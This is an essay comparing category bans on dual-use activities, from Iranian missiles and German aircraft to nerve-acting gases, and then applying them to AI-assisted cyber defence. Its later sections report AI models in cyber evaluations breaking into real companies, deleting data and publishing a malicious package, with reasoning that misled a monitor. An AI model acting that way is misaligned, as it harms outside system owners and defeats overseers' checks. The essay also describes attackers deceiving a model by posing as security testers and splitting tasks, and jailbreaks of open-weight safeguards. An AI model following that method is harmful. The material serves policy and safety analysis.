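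The UN Security Council's rule for Iran was similar at first. In 2010, the Council decided that Iran "shall not" undertake any activity related to ballistic missiles "capable of delivering nuclear weapons", according to Iran Watch's *What the Iran Deal Says (and Doesn’t Say) about Iran’s Ballistic Missiles*. The Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), which endorsed the nuclear deal with Iran, replaced this with weaker wording. It only "called upon" Iran to refrain, and it covered missiles "designed to be capable of delivering nuclear weapons".

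The new verb turned an order into an appeal. Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, described the paragraph to parliament as "non-binding", according to the Wisconsin Project, which runs Iran Watch. The added words "designed to be" made the rule depend on purpose again. Inspectors can use a missile's range, diameter and payload capacity to estimate whether it can carry a nuclear warhead, but they need evidence about its designers to establish what it was designed for.

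Iran used both changes. It insisted that none of its missiles were "designed" to carry nuclear weapons and kept developing better ones, according to the Washington Institute. FDD, a Washington think tank critical of the deal, countered in a 2017 brief that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had obtained documents about suspicious work for the Shahab-3 missile, and that Iran had never fully answered questions about that work. The US representative argued in a Council debate, recorded by Crisis Group, that Iran's satellite launchers used technology "virtually identical to, and interchangeable with," that of nuclear-capable missiles. That might have settled the matter under the 2010 wording, but it did not establish the designers' aims, which mattered under the 2015 wording.

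The old resolution's firmer wording did not stop Iran from testing missiles, but it made a violation much easier to establish. Iran tested its Emad missile in October 2015, while that resolution was still in force, and a UN panel of experts found a violation within about two months. After Iran's tests in March 2016, under the new wording, Western governments objected, but Russia denied that there had been any violation, and the Council took no action.

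The appeal to Iran lapsed on 18 October 2023 (United Nations, 2023). In September 2025 Britain, France and Germany used a procedure in the deal to restore the older resolutions, including the words "capable of". Iran, Russia and China rejected the move as invalid.

### Weapons research in the Iran deal

The same negotiators chose stronger wording for research. Section T of the 2015 deal deals with the sort of work whose purpose the IAEA had struggled to judge in its inquiry into Iran's past. Iran promised not to engage in:

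- designing, acquiring or using computer models that simulate nuclear explosive devices;
- work on explosively driven neutron sources, which can help start a chain reaction;
- work on multi-point detonation systems "suitable for" a nuclear explosive device;
- work on certain high-speed cameras and X-ray equipment "suitable for" developing one.

"Suitable for" describes what equipment can do, so Iran could not defend a detonation system by saying that its engineers meant it for the oil industry. The deal's Joint Commission, on which all the parties sat, could approve detonation systems and diagnostic equipment for non-nuclear purposes if Iran asked in advance and accepted monitoring. The commission could not approve computer models or neutron sources.

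Section T was therefore only partly a category ban. For equipment with plausible civilian uses, it still tested purpose, but Iran bore the burden of proof. In the earlier inquiry, inspectors had to show years later that detonators had probably been for a bomb, and they could not. Under Section T, Iran had to argue that its purpose was civilian before starting work, and the detonators would have been illegal without approval.

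Checking compliance was harder. The section before Section T, on other methods of separating uranium, explicitly gives the IAEA access to verify Iran's compliance. Section T provides only for the monitoring of approved work. Inspectors could still use the deal's general procedure for suspicious sites, under which a dispute over access could last 24 days: 14 for Iran and the agency to agree, 7 for the Joint Commission and 3 for Iran to comply. That was much shorter than the three and a half years between the IAEA's request to visit Parchin and its director general's visit, but someone could delete a computer model in minutes.

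The ban on computer models was therefore precise, but inspectors had almost no way to check compliance. It might still have been useful if a defector or an intelligence service had obtained such a model, because Iran could not have defended the model as legitimate research. The ban barely restricted civilian work, since hardly anyone outside a weapons programme needs to simulate a bomb.

Section T has no expiry date, whereas many of the deal's limits on enrichment were to last 10 or 15 years. But the United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding its enrichment limits the following year. Outsiders cannot easily establish whether Iran kept to Section T.

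### German aircraft after the First World War

According to ADL, a German association of aviation historians, the Treaty of Versailles prohibited German air forces but implied that Germany could have civil aviation. The Allies first banned all aircraft building for six months from January 1920, then extended the ban to May 1922. Vocke's history of the German aircraft register, *Zulassung und Kennzeichnung der deutschen Zivilflugzeuge 1914-1934* (1981), reports that Allied inspectors counted 190 aircraft that German companies had built or were building despite the ban, around 100 of them Junkers F 13 airliners. The manufacturers argued that the Allies had already approved these types as civilian.

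In May 1921, Germany agreed to accept whatever definition of a civil aircraft the Allies chose. It had rejected this demand earlier that year but gave way when they threatened to occupy the Ruhr, its main industrial region. The definition came a year later and consisted mostly of numerical limits. According to Papers Past's *German Air Traffic*, a newspaper report from July 1922, an aeroplane counted as military if it could reach an altitude of 4,000 metres, fly at 170 kilometres per hour, carry more than 600 kilograms or fly without a pilot. The rules also limited fuel and the volume of airships. Manufacturers had to submit each design to an Allied committee before building it.

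These limits were proxies for military usefulness, and they also ruled out aircraft that were plainly civilian. The Staaken E 4/20 was a four-engined airliner for 12 to 18 passengers. It could fly at more than 200 kilometres per hour, almost as fast as the best fighters of 1920, so its owners had to scrap it in November 1922. Felix Kasinger, who directed the German manufacturers' association, complained that no sharp line yet separated military from civil aircraft. According to Papers Past's *German Aircraft*, he also argued that limiting power made flying more dangerous, because an aeroplane should be able to cruise on two-thirds of its power and keep the rest for bad weather.

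The British government did not apply these limits to its own airliners. When a member of Parliament asked in May 1923 how it defined a civil aircraft, the government answered that a British machine entering Germany had to be "designed for commercial use only, and not of a military type", while a German machine had to meet the Allied rules on power, ceiling, speed, fuel and load (Hansard, 1923). The Allies thus used a purpose test for British aircraft and a proxy for German ones. In December 1922 the air minister had told Parliament that Germany had made equal treatment a condition for British flights after the new year (Hansard, 1922).

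German companies found ways around the limits. Vocke describes how Junkers got its three-engined G 24 approved by presenting it as the "G 23", with weaker engines, and then flew the powerful version on German routes under Swiss and Swedish registration. In September 1925 the German transport ministry reprimanded Junkers because its partner companies had publicly named some of these "Swedish" aircraft after German places. Dornier built flying boats in Italy that were too powerful to be legal in Germany.

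By then ordinary airliners were outgrowing the limits, which the Allies had loosened only slightly. Performance limits on AI chips would have the same problem, because a fixed number goes out of date quickly in a fast-moving field. The Allies dropped the restrictions on civil aircraft in an agreement dated 7 May 1926 (UK Parliament, *Protocol constituting an Agreement for the application of Article 198*, 1926), but German military aircraft stayed illegal. Vocke gives improved relations between France and Germany as one reason the Allies dropped the restrictions.

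### Incapacitating gases and the police

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets states use toxic chemicals for law enforcement. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an incapacitating gas into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding an audience hostage. The gas killed many of the hostages. LatestLY quotes a US State Department statement that puts the number of dead hostages at 129.

These chemicals act on the central nervous system. They include the opioid fentanyl, which doctors use safely because they can measure the dose and watch the patient. A gas in a large room spreads unevenly, people vary in how they react, and police need it to work fast. A dose that quickly overcomes a gunman at the back may therefore kill a hostage near the vent. Tear gas, by contrast, mainly irritates the senses, and its effects soon pass.

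Under the law enforcement exception, a government could also develop such a gas, and the devices to spread it, for military use and say they were for its police. The US State Department later wrote that it campaigned to close the exception partly in direct response to concern that Russia and Iran were pursuing these chemicals for offensive purposes.

In October 2019, after more than a decade of lobbying, supporters submitted a draft decision on the aerosolised use of chemicals that act on the central nervous system, according to a joint statement published by the OPCW (2021). OPCW members adopted it on 1 December 2021 by 85 votes to 10. The operative sentence of the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) declares such use "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". A related paragraph classes munitions designed to cause harm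 by releasing these aerosols as chemical weapons.

Supporters said this imposed no new obligations and only clarified what the convention already meant, in a passage quoted in a lecture by Dando (2020), a British specialist in chemical and biological arms control. Russia had wanted a long study and agreed definitions first. Its envoy, Alexander Shulgin, told TASS that the decision contradicted the convention and did not specify which chemicals it covered, although farming, medicine and other fields used about 10,000 such substances. The lack of a list leaves some room for argument, but the decision concerns the release of these chemicals as an aerosol for law enforcement, so it does not affect a hospital's use of fentanyl or a farmer's use of pesticide.

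The decision is also narrower than it may seem. OPCW (2021) stresses that it does not address other permitted purposes, so a laboratory could still study these aerosols and say it was working on protection against chemical weapons. The members removed only law enforcement as an excuse, and the gas had proved so dangerous to the public that they had good reason to do so even if every police force was sincere. Fewer than half of the organisation's 193 members voted for the decision, and ten, including Russia, opposed it. Witnesses would probably notice another case like the Moscow theatre, but secret development is much harder to detect.

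### International ownership

In 1946 the American government considered how to ban individual states from dangerous nuclear work without losing the benefits of nuclear work. The Acheson–Lilienthal report argued that peaceful and military nuclear work had most of their steps in common. A treaty that only banned bombs and sent inspectors to national plants would therefore fail, because the inspectors would have to judge what each government intended to do with its material.

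The plan instead divided nuclear activities into dangerous and safe ones. An international authority would own or control uranium mines and run the plants that enriched uranium or produced plutonium. Governments and companies could carry out safe activities, such as using radioactive isotopes in medicine. Any national enrichment plant would be a violation, so inspectors would not need to determine its purpose.

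For a customer, this resembled the Non-Proliferation Treaty's later offer of peaceful explosions. Unlike the treaty, the 1946 plan would eventually have required the existing nuclear power to give up its own dangerous plants.

The plan was never tried. Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946, adding punishments that no state could veto. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to give up its bombs first, while the United States wanted to keep them until the controls were working. The Soviet government also objected to foreign control over part of its economy, and it was building its own bomb. The plan might also have failed technically, because it relied partly on "denaturing" nuclear fuel to make it unsuitable for bombs, which turned out to be much less effective than its supporters hoped. Its failure shows how hard it was to get two rivals to accept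 international ownership, but not whether the arrangement would have worked if they had accepted it.

### Why uranium enrichment stayed legal

Uranium enrichment raises the problem of intent about as sharply as any technology, because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, most power reactors need 3–5%, and bombs typically use about 90%. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units:

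separative work = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

P, W and F are the masses of product, waste and feed in kilograms, and p, w and f are the shares of uranium-235 in each. If the waste contains 0.3%, making one kilogram of 90% uranium from natural uranium takes about 193 units. A country can do this by first making about 27 kilograms of 4% reactor fuel, which takes about 143 units, and then enriching it further and returning the leftovers at natural concentration. A country with a stock of reactor fuel has already done nearly three-quarters of the enrichment work for a bomb. On the same assumptions, a country with 60% uranium has done about 98%.

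Enrichment stayed legal mainly because so many countries depend on it. Most of the world's power reactors need enriched fuel. Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil enrich uranium without having nuclear weapons, and would have resisted a ban. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty also recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination", though governments dispute whether that right includes enrichment.

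Material accounting also gives inspectors some warning if a declared plant starts making bomb material, so other governments may have time to react. Secret plants are a more serious weakness.

In 2006 the Security Council ordered Iran to suspend all uranium enrichment, whatever its purpose. Iran then had a few hundred centrifuges, and by 2013 it had installed about 19,000. The 2015 deal allowed enrichment again within limits. Iran could keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and, for 15 years, could enrich only at Natanz. It also had to admit inspectors there daily if they asked. While both sides kept to the deal, these limits restrained Iran more than the total ban had.

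### Comparing the cases

| Case | Could outsiders see the activity? | Was the civilian version technically the same? | Civilian value lost | Who imposed the rule? | Exceptions | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNEs (1996) | Yes, unless very small | Nearly | Little | Most states, by treaty | None without an amendment | No PNE since, but the treaty is not in force |
| North Korean launches (2009) | Yes | Mostly | Some | Security Council | None | No |
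| Iranian missiles (2010 wording) | Launches, yes | Satellite launchers mostly | Some | Security Council | None | No |
| Weapons research in Iran (2015) | Equipment sometimes, computer models hardly | Partly | Very little | Iran and six powers, after sanctions | Two of four activities, with approval | Unclear |
| German aircraft (1922) | Yes | Often | High | The victors of the war | Aircraft below the limits | Partly, until 1926 |
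| Incapacitating gases (2021) | Use, yes; development hardly | Yes | Little, given the danger | Majority vote of treaty members | Other permitted purposes | Unclear |
| Acheson–Lilienthal plan (1946) | Mines and large plants, mostly | Yes, for most steps | Little, if the authority supplied everyone | Nobody | Safe national activities | Never adopted |
| Enrichment | Declared plants, yes | Yes | Would be high | No general ban | Not applicable | Stayed legal |

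Doubt about intent alone has not led states to ban an activity. Uranium enrichment, for example, is still legal. In the appendix to *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) note that military and civilian versions of semiconductors and internal combustion engines are also hard to tell apart, yet governments have never seriously considered international limits on them. They caution, however, that governments would have gained little from limiting these technologies.

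Low civilian value explains more, since hardly anyone needed peaceful nuclear explosions, bomb simulations or fentanyl gas in a police siege. The German aircraft rules and the ban on North Korean launches do not fit this pattern, because airliners and satellites are useful. In both cases, powerful states imposed the restrictions on a weaker one. Vaynman and Volpe think the gap in power between victor and loser may explain arms controls after a war far better than technology does.

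The Allies and the Security Council imposed these bans on particular governments that they distrusted and had the power to restrict. British airliners raised the same technical question as German ones, but no Allied committee restricted them. Japanese and Indian satellite launchers also use technology that would be useful in missiles, but the Security Council has not banned either country's launches.

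Doubt about purpose helps explain how these bans were written. The Security Council prohibited "any launch" by North Korea rather than only military launches, and the Allies set a speed limit of 170 kilometres per hour rather than prohibiting only military aircraft. They did so because a rule about purpose would have started an argument over every rocket and airliner, like the one over Iran's missiles.

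Governments therefore seem to adopt category bans when few people want the civilian activity, or when the country that wants it is too weak to refuse. Coercion has produced bans that did not last. Germany moved production abroad, and North Korea accepted the sanctions and continued the banned activity. Both governments were unusually determined, so these cases may overstate how often imposed bans fail.

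A lasting ban probably needs a boundary that observers can recognise without asking about purpose and that technical progress will not soon overtake. A nuclear explosion is a much better boundary in these respects than an aircraft's top speed. People who wanted the civilian benefit also need another way to get it, or a reason to stop wanting it. Builders can dig a canal with ordinary explosives, but a country with power reactors cannot replace enriched uranium so easily. Binding the governments that wrote the rule probably also helps, as the test ban and the 2021 decision do, although this did not satisfy India or Russia.

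Only the ban on peaceful nuclear explosions clearly meets all of these conditions, and interest in them had largely disappeared before governments prohibited them. None of the cases here shows a category ban lasting despite strong civilian demand.

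## Can defensive cyber work with AI be told from preparation for attack?

Banks, hospitals and phone makers depend on people who look for flaws in software before criminals find them. A ban on the whole category of work, like the one on peaceful nuclear explosions (PNEs), was therefore never realistic. Defenders and attackers do the same thing at most stages of this work.

### From finding a flaw to using it

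A researcher who studies a web browser first looks for a vulnerability, then tries to write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. She does this because many apparent flaws turn out to be harmless, and the browser's maker needs to know which to fix first. An attacker would do the same work with the same tools and produce the same exploit.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained for security work, found two previously unknown flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. An attacker could combine the flaws to get past one of the browser's protections. OpenAI's staff checked the finding and reported it privately to Google, which issued a fix. A spy agency could have found the same flaws, kept them secret and used them with an identical exploit.

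| Stage | Defender | Attacker | What an outsider might see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | Searches its own code or public code | Searches public code or a copy | Hardly any difference |
| Proving it exploitable | Builds an exploit and tries it on its own machine | Does the same | Hardly any difference |
| Telling others | Reports it to whoever can fix it | Keeps it or sells it | Whether the maker hears of it |
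| Using it | Tests a system whose owner has agreed | Breaks into a system whose owner has not | Permission and target |

AI developers have focused their rules on the last stage. OpenAI forbids dual-use cyber work "carried out with malicious intent, without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization". The first condition concerns the user's purpose, while the other two depend on whether an owner gave permission and what it covered. Anthropic similarly allows users to look for vulnerabilities with the system owner's consent.

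Cyber investigators can ask the company that owns a network whether it hired someone to attack it. Observers of nuclear explosions had no comparable source. Nobody outside the Indian government, for example, could have confirmed that India's 1974 explosion was for mining copper.

Permission distinguishes a test from an attack, but not defensive research from preparation for an attack. A military unit can buy the control equipment that a foreign power station uses and develop exploits against it in its own laboratory. Because the unit owns the equipment, it needs no one else's permission. Until it uses the exploits, the main outward difference between it and a defensive laboratory is that it doesn't report the flaws to the manufacturer.

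An agency may stay silent about a security flaw for more than one reason. The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to report a flaw to the maker or keep it for intelligence, police or military use. An agency still waiting for that decision may have no settled intent to discover.

Disclosure can also help attackers. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (October 2026), Ament, Edelman and Barry describe an experiment with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. They gave it security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked backwards from the fixes to the flaws and produced working exploits for six recent releases, for about $1,000 in computing each. Mozilla's purpose in publishing the fixes was plainly defensive, but attackers could use them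 to find the flaws.

### Export controls on intrusion software

Governments ran into these problems well before AI models could write exploits. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 states that coordinated export controls on arms and dual-use goods, added rules on "intrusion software". Members worried about companies selling surveillance tools to repressive governments.

The definition of intrusion software covered software designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and then to extract or alter data or make a program run someone else's instructions. Members controlled the systems used to create, deliver and operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but did not propose to license the software itself.

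This definition depended on technique, so it also covered much defensive work. A German researcher who sent an American company details of an exploit so it could fix its product might have been exporting technology for developing intrusion software. A firm with security staff in three countries might have needed a licence before they could discuss an attack on the firm. When the US Commerce Department published a draft rule in May 2015, security companies and researchers objected so strongly that the government never adopted it and went back to renegotiate the definition. That year Hewlett-Packard pulled out of a hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal uncertainty.

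In December 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Both exemptions require the information to go to people responsible for fixing the flaw or dealing with the incident. The members also excluded software that only installs updates with the owner's permission. The United States introduced the controls in 2021, with a broad licence exception. An exporter cannot use the exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on a system without the owner's permission.

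The exemption for disclosure still mentions purpose, but it ties purpose to an act that is hard to fake. An attacker who reported a flaw to the product's maker to qualify for the exemption would probably lose the exploit, because the maker would fix the flaw. An honest researcher gives up almost nothing by making the same report. Few of the costly signals discussed for AI separate honest from dishonest actors so well.

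The arrangement has limited reach, however. It is not legally binding, China is not a member, and it does not cover a spy agency that uses its own exploits at home, because nothing is exported.

### The false security testers of 2025

An export official can take weeks to decide on a licence, but an AI developer has to decide within seconds whether to answer a request, often with only the user's explanation to go on.

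Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a case in which the explanation was false. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using Claude Code, its programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

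The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were running defensive tests. They also divided the campaign into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and they did not show the model the larger plan. Most of the software they used was ordinary open-source penetration testing software, which also fit their story.

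The cover story worked for long enough to get the campaign started, but Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. At its peak, the campaign sent thousands of requests, often several a second. In the ten days after detection, investigators worked out the campaign's extent, banned the accounts and notified affected organisations.

Parts of the campaign would also have been hard to explain as a penetration test. A penetration tester normally works for a client that has agreed which systems will be tested, and can stop after showing that an intruder could do serious harm. These operators had Claude sort stolen records by intelligence value and create a hidden account for later access. The number of targets was less conclusive, because a large testing firm may well have 30 clients. But any target could have said that it had never hired the attackers.

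It is hard to know how often this trick succeeds, because Anthropic can count only the people it catches posing as testers and sees only what people do with Claude. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers further operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, so the 2025 campaign was not the last attempt to use its models this way.

### Why filters raise so many false alarms

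Developers usually start with a classifier, a filter that can block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. In a July version of its rules, Anthropic blocked dual-use cyber work by default and let defenders apply for an adjustment.

Even an accurate filter will mostly flag honest people if attackers are rare. Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is malicious, and that the filter catches 95% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones. These figures are invented. Out of 100,000 requests, the results would be:

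| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All requests | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Of the 1,094 flagged requests, 95 are malicious, or about 9%. A flag is strong evidence because it multiplies the odds that a request is malicious by 95, but those odds started at 1 to 999. A company that banned everyone behind a flagged request would ban more than ten honest users for each attacker.

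Even if the filter caught every malicious request, the share of flagged requests that are malicious would still be about 9%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise that share to 49%. False alarms therefore matter much more than the few attackers the filter misses, at least for judging whether a flagged request is malicious.

In practice, a filter's errors fall mainly on defenders. Someone who analyses malicious software for a living may trigger it all day, while an accountant may almost never do so. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across frontier models. In June 2026 Anthropic said that making safeguards both strong and precise enough was a major challenge, because cyber skills have helpful and destructive uses.

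Account monitoring can help because it combines evidence from many requests. With the same invented figures, an honest user who sends 100 requests will trigger one false alarm on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more false alarms is below one in ten million. An attacker who sends 100 malicious requests will trigger about 95 alarms.

The calculation fails in two common cases. An attacker who splits the work into innocent-looking pieces, as the 2025 group did, will trigger far fewer alarms. And the malware analyst's false alarms are not independent, because they all come from the same job. The developer needs to know who she is and what her job involves to distinguish her from an attacker.

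### Vetting the user

The trusted access programmes of OpenAI and Anthropic collect this information in advance. As of December 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, each with looser safeguards than the one before:

| Tier | Main work allowed | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to incidents, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | No default limit for organisations | 2 days |
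| Red Team Access | Penetration testing and writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | 2 weeks |
| Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company's own red team, the staff who attack its systems to find weaknesses, must supply evidence such as professional certificates, published research or a redacted test report. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand. The US government helps review applications for the highest tier.

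Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data at every tier. It also prohibits any request with "stated malicious intent", but that rule applies only to people who disclose their intent.

The red team's confirmation is useful because it concerns permission rather than purpose. But the red team itself provides it, so Anthropic still relies largely on the team's word about any particular test. A stronger check would compare the addresses the model attacks with a list signed by their owner. This would be more intrusive, and clients might not want an AI company to know which of their systems are being tested.

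The programme also uses an applicant's customers as a proxy for military purpose. Anthropic said in October 2026 that it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they are more likely to pass capabilities on or repurpose them. It also considers whether someone could compel an organisation to hand over its access. An applicant's customers are easier to check than its intent, but they are a rather crude proxy. The programme might delay a contractor that protects an army's payroll system while letting through a commercial firm with a dishonest employee. Official users are not completely banned, since government red teams can apply.

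OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the outer filters from a general-purpose model for approved defensive work, while Daybreak Red provides models trained to refuse fewer requests. OpenAI tested them in August 2026 on advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits. The general model completed 1.5% of the requests with its usual filters and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a Daybreak Red model, completed 95.0%.

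These completion rates do not measure errors, because a refusal is a mistake only if the user is an authorised tester rather than a thief, and no one can tell which from the request alone. They do show that, for this kind of work, passing the first tier's checks makes almost no difference to what a user can do, and that in the second tier OpenAI depends almost entirely on having chosen its users well.

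It also has to make sure that the person using an account is the approved user. Since September 2026, individual Daybreak accounts have required hardware security keys, which make a stolen password much less useful. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that automated requests to the newest model must by default come from approved networks.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing took a different approach in April 2026, choosing users partly for the software they were responsible for. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) named Apple, Google, Microsoft and eight other partners that would use Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model for defence. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access too. Apple needs nobody's permission to examine its own operating system and has a strong reason to repair it, so its stated defensive purpose is unusually believable.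 Anthropic's later account, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reports that participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

This method favours large organisations. An independent tester may be just as honest, but she works mainly on other people's systems, so she has no product of her own to cite. Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into its Specialized Access tier in October and offered the other tiers to more applicants.

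Vetting also identifies a person or an organisation at a particular time, but cannot establish what they will later do with an exploit. An approved tester might keep a copy when she changes jobs, or an intruder might steal it from her employer. Anthropic requires most participants to let it retain their data, so investigators can review what somebody asked the model to do, but they cannot follow an exploit after it leaves the conversation.

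### When the developers' own tests reached real systems

AI companies also ask the public to accept their stated purpose. They test whether their models can carry out cyberattacks, and say they do this to make the models safer. In 2026, some of these tests turned into real intrusions.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three cases on 30 July. In August the company found a fourth while gathering records for an outside investigation. It then searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other case as serious. Anthropic examined the first three cases in depth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given a model internet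 access.

Each of Anthropic's four incidents began as an exercise in which the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional organisation's computer. The model was told there was no internet connection, but a set-up error had left one open. The instructions also did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack.

Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise, then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library from which programmers install software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it identified them as real.

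Nothing suggests that Anthropic or the firm that built the exercises wanted to break into anyone's systems. But the systems' owners could not have known this from their records, and they had not given permission. These were unauthorised intrusions by the test that developers apply to their own users, whatever the purpose of the exercise.

It was also unclear what the models had been trying to do in these incidents. In July, Anthropic said the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, as they had repeatedly written in their reasoning. In September, it withdrew this explanation and conceded that it should not have inferred a model's beliefs from the model's statements.

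To investigate the question, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original record, changed the evidence it saw, and checked whether its behaviour changed. This would be impossible with a human suspect. Given clearer evidence that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued the attack. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence with a bias towards continuing.

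Added clues that the attack was unauthorised made Opus 4.7 much less likely to proceed. This suggests that clearer instructions about permission would have helped in that case, though perhaps not with Mythos 5.

Even with full access to its own model, the company could not establish exactly what was behind the model's statements. Measurements of the model's internal activity gave only weak evidence that its writing differed from its internal state. One type of automated monitor, which read the model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning misled it into treating the targets as simulated. The 2025 operators had similarly used a false story to mislead Claude.

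Some other safeguards relied on behaviour rather than explanations. Anthropic found that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three of the main incidents, but the testers had switched such safeguards off, as is usual when measuring dangerous capabilities. The company has also agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, broad access to records and staff so that it can conduct its own investigation. That should be better evidence of Anthropic's good faith than another company statement.

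OpenAI had a similar incident in July, when models in its test environments broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, published in November, introduced a model trained to stay within the limits a researcher sets. To test this, OpenAI gave the model a difficult task surrounded by easy but forbidden targets. Riley reports that the model attacked a forbidden target in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6-Cyber. When safety instructions were added, the new model attacked no forbidden targets.

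This greatly reduces the problem of models exceeding their permission, but it doesn't protect against a dishonest user who lists someone else's network as an authorised target.

### A mathematical result that is also an attack

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, based on results that an internal Claude model found. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and cryptographers use lattices with hundreds of dimensions. Certain points in such a grid are extremely hard to find, and designers use this difficulty to make encryption that should resist quantum computers.

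One paper presents a new quantum attack on some problems involving structured lattices, whose repeating patterns make encryption faster. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential. For example, for a problem of size n = 1,024, the quasi-polynomial n^(log₂ n) is 2^100, while the exponential 2^n is 2^1,024. The other three papers support the security of some lattice systems, as The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) explains.

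It makes little sense to ask whether this research was mathematics or code-breaking, because people trying to prove a system secure study the same problem as people trying to break it, and they may not learn until the end which of them has succeeded. Even an honest statement of purpose at the start would not have predicted whether the result would help attackers.

Anthropic's handling of the results is more informative. It published them with computer-checked proofs, while an organisation that wanted to read other people's messages would have had a strong reason to keep such a method secret. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the main American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology said on 3 December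 that it remained confident in them.

Publication can also help attackers. The panel expects the attack to improve, and an intelligence service can store encrypted messages now and hope to read them later. Replacing encryption across the internet takes years, so designers cannot simply repair a weakness as Google did with V8. In this case, the early warning seems worth more than the help to attackers, since the published method does not break the standards in use and would need a quantum computer.

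An organisation might publish some discoveries and withhold others, and outsiders can judge only the ones they see. That same week, Britain's cybersecurity agency said that Anthropic's papers were separate from unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use, which had led American officials to urge a faster change of systems. It may be right to delay publishing those discoveries until people can protect themselves, but an outsider cannot easily tell such a delay from a decision to keep the discoveries for use in attacks.

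### Models that nobody can vet

Identity checks and account monitoring work only if the developer runs the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can use it without an account and try to remove its safeguards.

Open-weight models are several months behind the best closed models at cyber work. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, compared GLM-5.3 with closed models and found a gap of 6 to 7 months. The two studies used different models and tests, so the difference between their estimates does not show that the gap is widening.

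Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes GLM-5.3, used filters, monitoring and training to try to distinguish malicious requests from bug fixing and authorised tests, according to Baptista and Chen's report for Reuters. Critics told the reporters that such safeguards are harder to enforce once other people can alter the model. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against safeguarded Claude models.

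Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its comparison should be read with some caution, but others found similar weaknesses in the previous version, GLM-5.2. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, reported that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites tests by the nonprofit SaferAI in which the model refused none of the offensive cyber tasks.

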